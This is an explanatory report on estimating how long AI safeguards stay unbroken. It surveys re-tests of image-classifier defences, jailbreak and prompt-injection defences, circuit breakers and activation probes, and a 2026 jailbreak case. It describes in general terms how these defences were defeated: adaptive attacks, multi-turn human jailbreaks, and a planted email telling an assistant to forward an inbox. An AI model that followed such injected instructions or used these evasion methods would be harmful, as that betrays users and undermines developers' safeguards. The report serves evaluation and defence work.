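# How Long Will an Unbroken AI Safeguard Last? Estimating Its Survival from the Record of Similar Defences

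## What an unbroken safeguard is, and what has to be estimated

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop people from misusing a model or passing off its output as human work. Developers train some safeguards into the model and add others around it, as filters on its inputs and outputs. A break is a demonstration that a safeguard fails to do what its makers claimed, under the conditions they claimed. A safeguard is unbroken as long as no break is publicly known, so an unbroken safeguard may still be insecure. Estimating how long it will last means going from the fact that nobody has published a break to the probability that nobody will by a given date, mostly by looking at what happened to similar safeguards.

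Claude Fable 5, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows why that probability is useful. The model is very capable at hacking, so the public version came with a two-stage safeguard, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). First, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works). Anything it flags goes to a second language model trained as a classifier, and the two outputs together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

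Anthropic's main evidence was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to comply with most harmful requests in a domain. Entrants in a public prize competition had made about 100,000 attempts, which the company estimated took roughly 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one fairly simple task. Anthropic cautioned that these entrants had attacked a near copy of the safeguard, fitted to an older model, and could not automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block. It also noted that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had needed only a few hours with the launch version to get answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After two more days, its testers could get partway into longer tasks, though not reliably. The company forecast that its classifiers would hold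 for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and called the reported one narrow. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the Amazon report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Two weeks later, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the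 severity of the flaw as contested. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic's claim, as worded, still held after all this. But an official deciding whether to leave a model on the market needs to know how likely the claim is to hold until some later date, and "no universal jailbreak so far" does not give that probability.

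### Four kinds of safeguard

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model, such as hazardous virology, while leaving the rest alone. If it works, the model is unable to help with a harmful request, whereas ordinary safety training only teaches it to refuse. Success is hard to check, because a model that has lost the knowledge can give the same answers on an ordinary test as one that still has it but no longer outputs it.

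Tamper-resistant training is for open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, and they cannot be recalled afterwards. The owner of a copy can delete any filter around the model and can also fine-tune the model itself (train it further on examples they choose). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim can only be to make this onerous.

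A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in AI output, such as a slight bias in word choice that a detector with the right key can pick up. It is supposed to let someone recognise the output later, even after ordinary editing, without mistaking too many human writers' work for AI output. In some watermarks, the procedure that picks each next word adds the signal, and Casper and colleagues point out that a user who runs the model on their own computer can switch that procedure off.

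A representation-level defence monitors or changes the model's internal activations. Fable's probe monitors them, while other designs train the model so that its activations are disrupted when it starts to produce something harmful. Designers hope that attackers will find it harder to disguise what the model computes to answer a request than to disguise the request itself.

### The vocabulary of attack and forecast

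Each of these promises holds against a particular attacker. A threat model is the stated assumptions about what that attacker knows, can access and can spend. For example, it might assume an attacker who can send text to Fable 5 through a paid account but cannot see or alter its weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, because an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the network.

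An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. For example, an attacker who knows that a probe is in use might look for requests that it misses. Carlini and colleagues regard tests that use only non-adaptive attacks as nearly useless, because researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences and have no reason to expect them to work well on a new one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) repeats the point that a fixed attack on a fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can keep adjusting.

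A second-party test is an attempt to break a defence by people other than its authors, such as the UK institute's work on Fable 5. Authors who have spent months making a defence work are badly placed to break it. On tamper resistance, Casper and colleagues found that authors often reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, while outsiders who tested state-of-the-art defences found resistance to several hundred steps (a step is one update of the weights).

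The other terms come from forecasting. A reference class is the group of past cases used for comparison with a new case, such as all published text watermarks. The base rate is the share of that class in which the outcome occurred. If outsiders broke 16 of 20 such watermarks, the base rate is 80%. The hazard is the chance that someone breaks a still unbroken safeguard in the next unit of time or effort. If ten safeguards enter their second year unbroken and two are broken during that year, the hazard for the year is 20%.

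Effort works as well as time here. The security company Gray Swan publishes, in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets harmful help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which they are not quite, an attacker would reach an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one. (One success of this kind is far less than a universal jailbreak.)

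A censored case is a defence that nobody has broken by the end of the observation period, so its full lifetime is unknown. On 30 June, Fable 5 was a censored case with a lifetime of at least 21 days. Anthropic has since released two successors, most recently Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and attackers may well lose interest in the original before anyone learns its full lifetime. Leaving such cases out of the record makes safeguards look shorter-lived than they are, while counting them as permanent successes makes safeguards look longer-lived.

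### Why there may be no known break

A safeguard may have no reported breaks because it is sound, because nobody competent has tried to break it, or because somebody succeeded and kept quiet.

Fewer people try to break published defences than one might expect. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken more than 30 of them, complained in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) that hundreds or even thousands of people could now do the same, but hardly any of them race to do it, even for papers at the most prestigious conferences. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one before he did.

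People who break a safeguard may keep quiet about it for several reasons. Criminals have every reason not to advertise a working jailbreak, and honest researchers may have signed away the right to publish. OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks requires a non-disclosure agreement, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Others have nowhere to report what they find. According to Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. When the Amazon finding made news, 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, announced that it already had eleven. 0DIN has an interest in saying so, and the eleven may not include a universal jailbreak, but the public count had clearly been incomplete.

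The chance that a safeguard with no known break is sound depends on how many flawed safeguards attackers test and how many breaks they publish. Suppose that 10 of 100 safeguards are sound. Competent attackers test 60 of the 90 flawed ones and break them all, but publish only 50 of the breaks. Nobody attacks the other 30. That leaves 50 safeguards with no known break, of which one in five is sound. If attackers instead test all 90 of the same flawed safeguards and publish 85 breaks, 15 safeguards have no known break, and two in three of those are sound.

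### The inside view and the outside view

We can judge Fable's safeguard by studying its two stages, its training data and the hundred thousand failed attempts to break it. We can also set most of that aside and look at what happened to other safeguards that people made similar claims about. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called evidence about the case at hand singular and evidence about outcomes in similar cases distributional. They argued that forecasters rely on singular evidence even when distributional evidence is the better guide.

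Kahneman and Dan Lovallo introduced the names "inside view" and "outside view" later, in a 1993 paper that included a story from Kahneman's past. A team writing a school curriculum guessed that it would finish in 18 to 30 months, but it took eight years. After the guesses were in, Kahneman asked one member, an expert on curricula, how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years. He had known this all along, yet his own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

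In Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, a forecaster starts from the average of the reference class and moves towards their own estimate, which uses the evidence about the particular case. How far they move depends on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before. For safeguards, that average is discouraging. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences against adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) to be faulty. A developer's good test results should raise the estimate, but only to the extent that such results have predicted survival in the past. Even Anthropic, which had tested its safeguard, thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

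Sometimes the inside view is enough on its own. Carlini examined a defence with a claimed accuracy of over 60% at recognising handwritten digits when an attacker may shift every pixel by up to half the full range of brightness. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, and no classifier can then pick the right digit out of ten more than one time in ten, so the claim is false whatever the base rate. A valid proof of security under the stated threat model would be equally conclusive in a safeguard's favour. Without an argument of either kind, the outside view is the better place to start, although the estimate can depend heavily on which cases are chosen as similar.

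### Stating the claim so that it can fail

By launch day, Anthropic had shortened its claim to "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", in a statement quoted by ITPro. The shorter version left out the near copy, the missing automation and the UK institute's partial success. A forecaster can use a claim only if it includes the answers to five questions.

- What counts as a break? Anthropic separates minor jailbreaks, which unlock only things the filter blocks out of caution, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. It rated the Amazon finding minor. If any bypass counts, the UK institute had broken the safeguard before launch. The company also disputed a jailbreak that somebody alleged within days of the release, as SecurityWeek reported, so a claim needs a named judge as well as a definition. And the bar can move. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated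 1 September, the company reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which is a different statement from June's.

- With what access? *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists the usual grades, from white-box (full knowledge of the model and its defences) through grey-box and black-box to no-box (no knowledge and no direct access). Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and lacks only secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as keys. They also hold attackers to the terms: an attack outside the stated threat model may be valuable research, but it does not break the defence.

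- In which domain? A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the testing non-profit FAR.AI, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

- At what cost to the attacker? Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, got harmful help from that model on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% once they used a simple attack. A refusal rate measured with no attack at all says almost nothing about robustness. FAR.AI's statement in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is much better: it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000. Somebody with $50,000 is outside that claim, and the reader can see it.

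- By what date? Besides an end point, the date fixes the standard of comparison. In a draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the redeployment, a jailbreak scores by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools of the day. Getting a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software, would have been serious in December 2021. Today the identical output scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

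OpenAI's biology bounty comes close to meeting the whole list. It offers $25,000 for one universal jailbreak that gets past five set questions, in one product, within a fixed period. A full claim for Fable 5 might be that nobody outside Anthropic will publicly demonstrate a single technique that gets the model to complete eight of ten agreed hacking tasks before 1 July 2027. The technique would have to work through an ordinary paid account and take less than $50,000 in labour and computing, and the UK institute would judge the result. For a hosted model, the claim should also specify whether it covers one frozen version or the service as Anthropic maintains it, because the classifier that went live on 1 July was a different safeguard from the one of 9 June.

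### Measures of lifetime

Calendar time is the easiest measure to collect, but it overstates how much a safeguard has withstood when few people have been trying to break it. By 30 June, Fable 5 had gone 21 days without a known universal jailbreak, though it was switched off for 18 of those days.

Counting expert hours avoids crediting a safeguard for time when nobody was attacking it, but some hours test a safeguard more thoroughly than others. The 100,000 competition attempts in about 1,000 hours average one every 36 seconds, which suggests that many were quick tries. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent five days adapting one technique to the safeguard's launch configuration, then used it to get an older model behind that safeguard to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. A forecaster can probably learn more from those five days than from several hundred hours of casual attempts.

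Measuring an attack in money puts labour and computing on one scale and comes closest to the decision an attacker faces, though the figure goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. The number of queries sent to the model is a useful measure for hosted systems, where the operator can count and limit them, but not for a model on the attacker's own machine. Fine-tuning steps apply only where the attacker can retrain the model. They can be counted exactly, but Casper and colleagues warn that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

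Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model with tamper-resistant training and reports that 5,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning failed to recover the hazardous knowledge. Fourteen months later, a doctoral student recovers it after spending one working day preparing data and then running 6,000 steps, at two seconds a step, on eight rented processors that cost $2.50 an hour each.

| Measure | Lifetime of the invented safeguard | How it looks |
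|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 14 months | Durable |
| Fine-tuning steps | 6,000 | Durable |
| Expert hours | 8 | Fragile |
| Computing cost | $67 | Fragile |
| Queries to the developer | None | Not applicable |

The developer could accurately quote the first two rows, and a critic could accurately quote the next two. An attacker deciding whether to try cares about the working day and the $67. The fourteen months measure how long it took for anyone to become interested, and the next model with the same safeguard will not have that delay because the student's script now exists.

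## Collecting the record: defences for image classifiers

Image classifiers have the longest public record of defences and breaks. Researchers have been proposing defences for them, and breaking each other's, for more than a decade.

The adversarial examples in this record are mostly slightly altered pictures. If an attacker shifts every pixel in a picture of a truck by up to 3% of its range, the picture may look the same to a person, but the classifier may label it a frog. An attacker with full access to the network can calculate these changes from its gradient, which gives the direction to shift each pixel to most increase the classifier's error. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times, while keeping the total change within an agreed limit.

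Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter each one within a set limit. The usual test sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (ordinary photographs). On CIFAR-10, the attacker can usually change each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and an undefended network scores about 0%.

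### Four rounds of re-testing

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, five methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to fool the detector too, it succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

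A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested all nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but had no proof. They broke six completely and one partly, and did not break the other two. Two of the six they counted as completely broken kept 5% and 9% accuracy under attack. The partly broken defence was Defense-GAN, which redraws each image with a generative model before classifying it. The attack on it worked 45% of the time.

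In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences, one of them for speech recognition, from three leading conferences. They chose each to illustrate a distinct idea, and took only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. They reported on every defence they selected, whatever the result. All thirteen were less robust than claimed. Twelve of the teams that built the defences confirmed this, and the other did not reply.

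*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine recent defences that do extra computation on each image as it arrives, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network. The nine were meant to be a representative variety. None did as well as originally reported.

| Re-evaluation | Defences chosen | Robustness claimed | Robustness left | Publication to break |
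|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten methods from the first seven detection papers | Detection of most or all known attacks | None in five cases, slight in three, simple images only in two | About a year or less |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | All nine eligible at one conference | For example 46%, 60% and 80% | 9%, 0% and 30% | Broken before the conference met |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen, for variety of ideas | For example 48%, 50% and 57% | 0%, 0.2% and under 5% | From before the conference to about 14 months after |
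| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | Nine, as a representative variety | 35% to 79% | 4% to 67% | Mostly about a year or less |

The last column shows calendar time, not effort. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that he and three colleagues had spent two months on the thirteen defences, which had passed review at the best conferences in the field. Even if all four did nothing else, that is under three person-weeks per defence.

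The base rate from the 2022 results also depends on what counts as a break. All nine defences fell short of their claims, so by that standard the rate is 100%. But one fell only from a claimed 57.8% accuracy under attack to 52.2%, and just four lost more than half their claimed accuracy. Another standard is whether a defence improves on the same network without it. Five of the nine did not, and four of those made the network weaker, while multiplying the computing time by 2 to 407. The best of the others raised an unprotected network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, less than half of the 69.7% claimed.

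Defences continued to fail after 2022. One was the defence that Carlini refuted with a grey square, which a top security conference had accepted for 2024. He also broke it with a practical attack, changing one line of the authors' test code to reduce accuracy to 0%. The authors added a new component, and another one-line change defeated that. When they sent a third version, he broke it the same day.

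### Why the original tests misled

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine 2018 defences looked strong because the standard attack could not get a useful gradient from them. Some defences contained a step with no slope. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so a tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Other defences altered the image or the network at random, so a gradient calculated for one random draw was wrong for the next. A few put the image through so many rounds of processing that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

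These techniques hide adversarial examples from gradient-based search but do not remove them. Athalye and colleagues recovered usable gradients by replacing the step that blocked them with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over many random draws, and found that the adversarial examples were still there.

Some defence papers reported results that should have raised doubts about their own tests. The strongest version of thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy against an attack with full access to the network, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different network. Extra information cannot leave a competent attacker worse off, so the attack with full access must have been failing for some reason other than the strength of the defence. An attacker who can change an image by any amount should also succeed every time, so the test is flawed if the attacker ever fails.

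Other tests were misleading because their attacks were not adaptive. The 2017 detectors, for example, had learned to recognise the images that existing attacks produced. By 2020, ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, by Carlini's count, but all thirteen defences still failed.

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences without needing a new technique. The teams that built the defences had tested them with attacks that were adaptive but weak. One team had combined several networks and reported 48% accuracy after an attack of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and repeated attempts with a different kind of attack brought it to zero. Another team had trained a separate detector for each class of object, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to hold. But the team's own attack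 had tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, although fooling one was enough. A better-aimed attack cut accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in the other.

A forecaster should give an author's own adaptive test some weight, but not much. The three defences without such a test ended up about as weak as an undefended network. Of the ten that had one, three kept a third or more of their accuracy in at least one version. All three of those versions included adversarial training, which is probably why they held up better.

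Carlini's explanation is partly that authors had little incentive to break their own defence, because they would then have nothing to publish. He did not accuse anyone of running bad tests on purpose. Good attacks take time and skill, and too few reviewers could tell when an attack was poor.

### Adversarial training

The two defences that stood in 2018 both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training, teaches it the correct labels for the altered images, and repeats this as the network improves. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the customary limit, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for it. The other kept 15% at about half that limit, compared with the 16% claimed. Both teams had attacked their own defences properly, which led at least one of them to make a very modest claim.

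The evidence for adversarial training is that strong attacks have kept failing on a fairly stable share of images, but there is no proof of its robustness. It gives only limited protection against kinds of change the developer did not train on, and it makes the network worse at classifying ordinary images.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss of accuracy on ordinary images for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of strong attacks on every entry. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on ordinary images, compared with 99.5% on ordinary images for the best unprotected model. Average accuracy under attack is much lower, at 53% on CIFAR-10, 47% on ImageNet at half the customary limit, and 32% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object. The robust models' accuracy on ordinary images is on average about 8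 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17 points lower on CIFAR-100 than that of the same or a similar network trained normally.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% to about 75% since 2018, although the newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's list date from 2024. The 75% may be slightly too high. An adversarially trained network with an add-on called MeanSparse achieved it. On CIFAR-100, the same add-on seemed to raise the leading model's score from 42.67% to 44.78%, but an attack adapted to the add-on reduced this to 42.25%. Later attacks have lowered the score of the leading model without the add-on by 0.01 percentage points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network of the same design as the record holder, but without MeanSparse, first on CIFAR-10.

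These gains have not made commercial systems robust. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used freely available models and a method from 2016 to alter images, then showed the images to commercial models that read images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or overlook explicit content, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and task. The researchers call the problem "still largely unsolved".

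### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to an image within a stated distance can alter the model's answer. The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes and extends the method.

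Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. That answer then cannot change within a distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the distance is about 1.16. (Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.) The system has to estimate p from a sample, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Sun and colleagues set it at no more than 0.1% per image.

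A better attack cannot overturn such a certificate, but the certificate covers only changes within the certified distance, and a certified answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the images that the system gets right and certifies. On CIFAR-10, an existing system with little noise (σ = 0.25) got 86.6% of images right. Its certified accuracy was 57.0% at a distance of 0.5 and zero at 1.0. With four times the noise, its certified accuracy at 1.0 rose to 19.3%, but it got only 48.0% of images right. Sun and colleagues' method, which chooses the noise level for each image separately, got 70.5% right, with a certified accuracy of 45.3% at 0.5 and 8.8% at 1.75.

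An attacker who shifts every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by the customary 8 steps moves the image a distance of about 1.75. Against that attacker, adversarial training keeps about 75% accuracy under known attacks, while this form of smoothing guarantees about 9% under any attack. The comparison is slightly unfair to smoothing, because its certificate also covers many other changes of the same total size.

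Certification is also slow, though it is getting faster. Standard smoothing took 14 seconds per image on a high-end consumer graphics card, and Sun and colleagues' version took 23. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed.

### The base rate in this record

Of the 41 defences in the four re-evaluations, 39 failed to deliver what their authors had claimed, a base rate of 95%. If a break means losing more than half of the claimed protection, roughly 30 broke, or a little over 70%. The second count is approximate because some of the results are hard to compare.

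Neither figure comes from a random sample. Researchers chose many of these targets because they found them interesting, and nobody has tested most of the rest. Carlini estimated that the latest three big machine-learning conferences each received 50 to 100 submitted defences, or 150 to 300 in total, while he and his colleagues examined thirteen from five conferences. The untested defences may be better or worse than the tested ones.

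The two earlier rounds are less open to this objection, because Carlini and Wagner took the first detection papers to appear, and Athalye and colleagues took every eligible defence at one conference. Together they broke 17 of 19 defences, nearly all from a time when few authors ran adaptive tests. The break rate also depends on which defences are eligible. Athalye and colleagues left out two ICLR 2018 defences that had proofs, and if those proofs hold, including them lowers the conference's rate from 7 in 9 to 7 in 11.

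## Collecting the record: defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection

People attack language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions for the model in something it will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. For example, an assistant summarising an inbox might follow a planted message that tells it to forward the inbox to a stranger. Researchers usually report a success rate, the share of harmful requests the model answers or of planted instructions it carries out.

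### Twelve defences in October 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences, chosen to cover four approaches. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and included Carlini and Tramèr, who had already broken many of the image defences.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers. Three more (StruQ, MetaSecAlign and circuit breakers) retrain the model. Four are filters, separate classifiers that look for planted instructions. The last two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while reading the untrusted text, and treats failure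 to do so as a sign of tampering. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions.

The attacks used existing methods. A program proposed attacks, scored the responses and revised the most promising attempts, usually with a language model. Seven of the defences in the table protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When that model had no defence, a fixed attack from a standard test set succeeded 30% of the time, and the adapted attack succeeded 100% of the time.

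| Defence | Approach | Age in months | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 19 | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 10–21 | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | 16 or more | – | 98% |
| StruQ | Training | 20 | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 3 | 5% | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | 16 | – | 100% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 10–21 | 15% | 90% |
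| PromptGuard | Filter | 5 | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Up to 9 | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Up to 9 | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Up to 9 | Near 0% | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret | Up to 9 | 0% | 89% |

(A range of ages means that only the year of publication is known. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy at the task the attacker wanted done, which was about as high as with no defence.)

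All twelve fell far short of their claims, so the base rate is 100% on either of the standards used for the image defences. The ages show only the longest each defence can have lasted, because they are measured to the date this team published. Circuit breakers, for example, had failed an outside test about a month after they were published.

A few defences did give some protection. On GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the adapted attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

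Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence would break but didn't try to measure how much effort a break takes. Their program could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. When it succeeded, the median number of attempts was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model. Against the filters, it also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider would seldom see.

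They also left out the designs most likely to survive. In a "plan-then-execute" system such as CaMeL, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted text cannot add an action. Such a design would have defeated the attack in most of the chosen scenarios, but it suits only tasks that a model can plan in advance. The 100% therefore applies to defences that rely on a model or classifier to recognise an attack. It is little evidence about defences that make the attack impossible by construction, just as the ICLR 2018 re-test was little evidence about defences with proofs.

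### Human attackers

People were still better than programs at attacking language models in 2025, although a program that follows the gradient does better than any person against image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 entrants, who could watch what the model did but did not know whether a defence was in place. In the 29 scenarios that both the entrants and a program attacked, at least one entrant succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%.

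Part of the crowd's advantage over the program came from its size. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. A few hired testers may therefore miss attacks that a crowd would find, even if each is as skilled as anyone in the crowd.

A year earlier, Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had shown that automated tests could be badly misleading. The team, mostly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, gave experienced testers an ordinary chat window and 240 harmful requests. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and some requests went to a second or third tester. The four targets were defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and had no filters around them.

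On the three versions that the team could also attack automatically, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. The fourth was Cygnet, a commercial model that used circuit breakers. Its makers had reported a 0% success rate for every text-based attack, but the testers achieved 70.4%. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

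The automated and human attacks differed mainly in the length of the conversation. The automated attacks used a single message, while 92% of the successful human attacks took several. Anyone who uses a chatbot can send a second message, so the makers had tested against an attacker more limited than an ordinary user.

### Circuit breakers

Developers can build a representation-level defence into the model or run it alongside. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, the best-known built-in example.

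The developer starts with two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations, and trains a copy of the model to treat them differently. Let h be the original model's activations on a piece of text and h′ the copy's activations on the same text. On harmful text, training minimises

max(0, cos(h, h′))

where cos is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. On ordinary text, training minimises the distance ‖h − h′‖. At first all the weight is on the harmful text, and by the end the two goals count equally. The finished model behaves normally until it starts to write something harmful. Its activations then turn away from those that would continue the answer, and the output usually becomes nonsense or a refusal.

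Zou and colleagues argued that circuit breakers should work against any attack, because the model would need much the same internal state to write a harmful answer however somebody asked for it. On Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate across ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. The rate was 0.8% for Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with related methods.

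Four outside teams then published tests.

| Date | Testers | What the attacker could do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Schwinn and Geisler | Feed the network arbitrary numbers in place of words | 100% on two models, against 9.6% and 15.7% reported |
| August 2024 | Li and colleagues | Chat | 70.4% on Cygnet |
| December 2024 | Bailey and colleagues | Feed in numbers, using the same ones for every request | 95% |
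| October 2025 | Nasr and colleagues | Send text and see the model's output probabilities | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the original test was faulty because, as with the image defences, an attacker who can feed a network any numbers should always succeed. They made three simple changes to the original attack and, with no further tuning, succeeded 100% of the time. This attack requires a copy of the model's weights, so it matters mainly for open-weight models. It also broke every model they tried that had no circuit breakers, so the result refutes the reported figures but doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless.

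The test by Li and colleagues is more damaging, because their attackers had no special access. It counts against the defence even though Zou and colleagues had tested only single messages, because they had claimed protection against attacks in general, which includes attacks made over a longer conversation.

The narrower claim that circuit breakers stop many attacks not designed to defeat them has held up. This makes them somewhat useful against casual misuse, but they lasted only one to two months against people who set out to break them.

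### Activation monitors

Activation monitors leave the model itself unchanged. The simplest is a linear probe, which calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activations at one point in the text, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed h, so the probe costs almost nothing. In an example that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Google has studied probes for its own models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise points to the saving from not running the text through a second language model.

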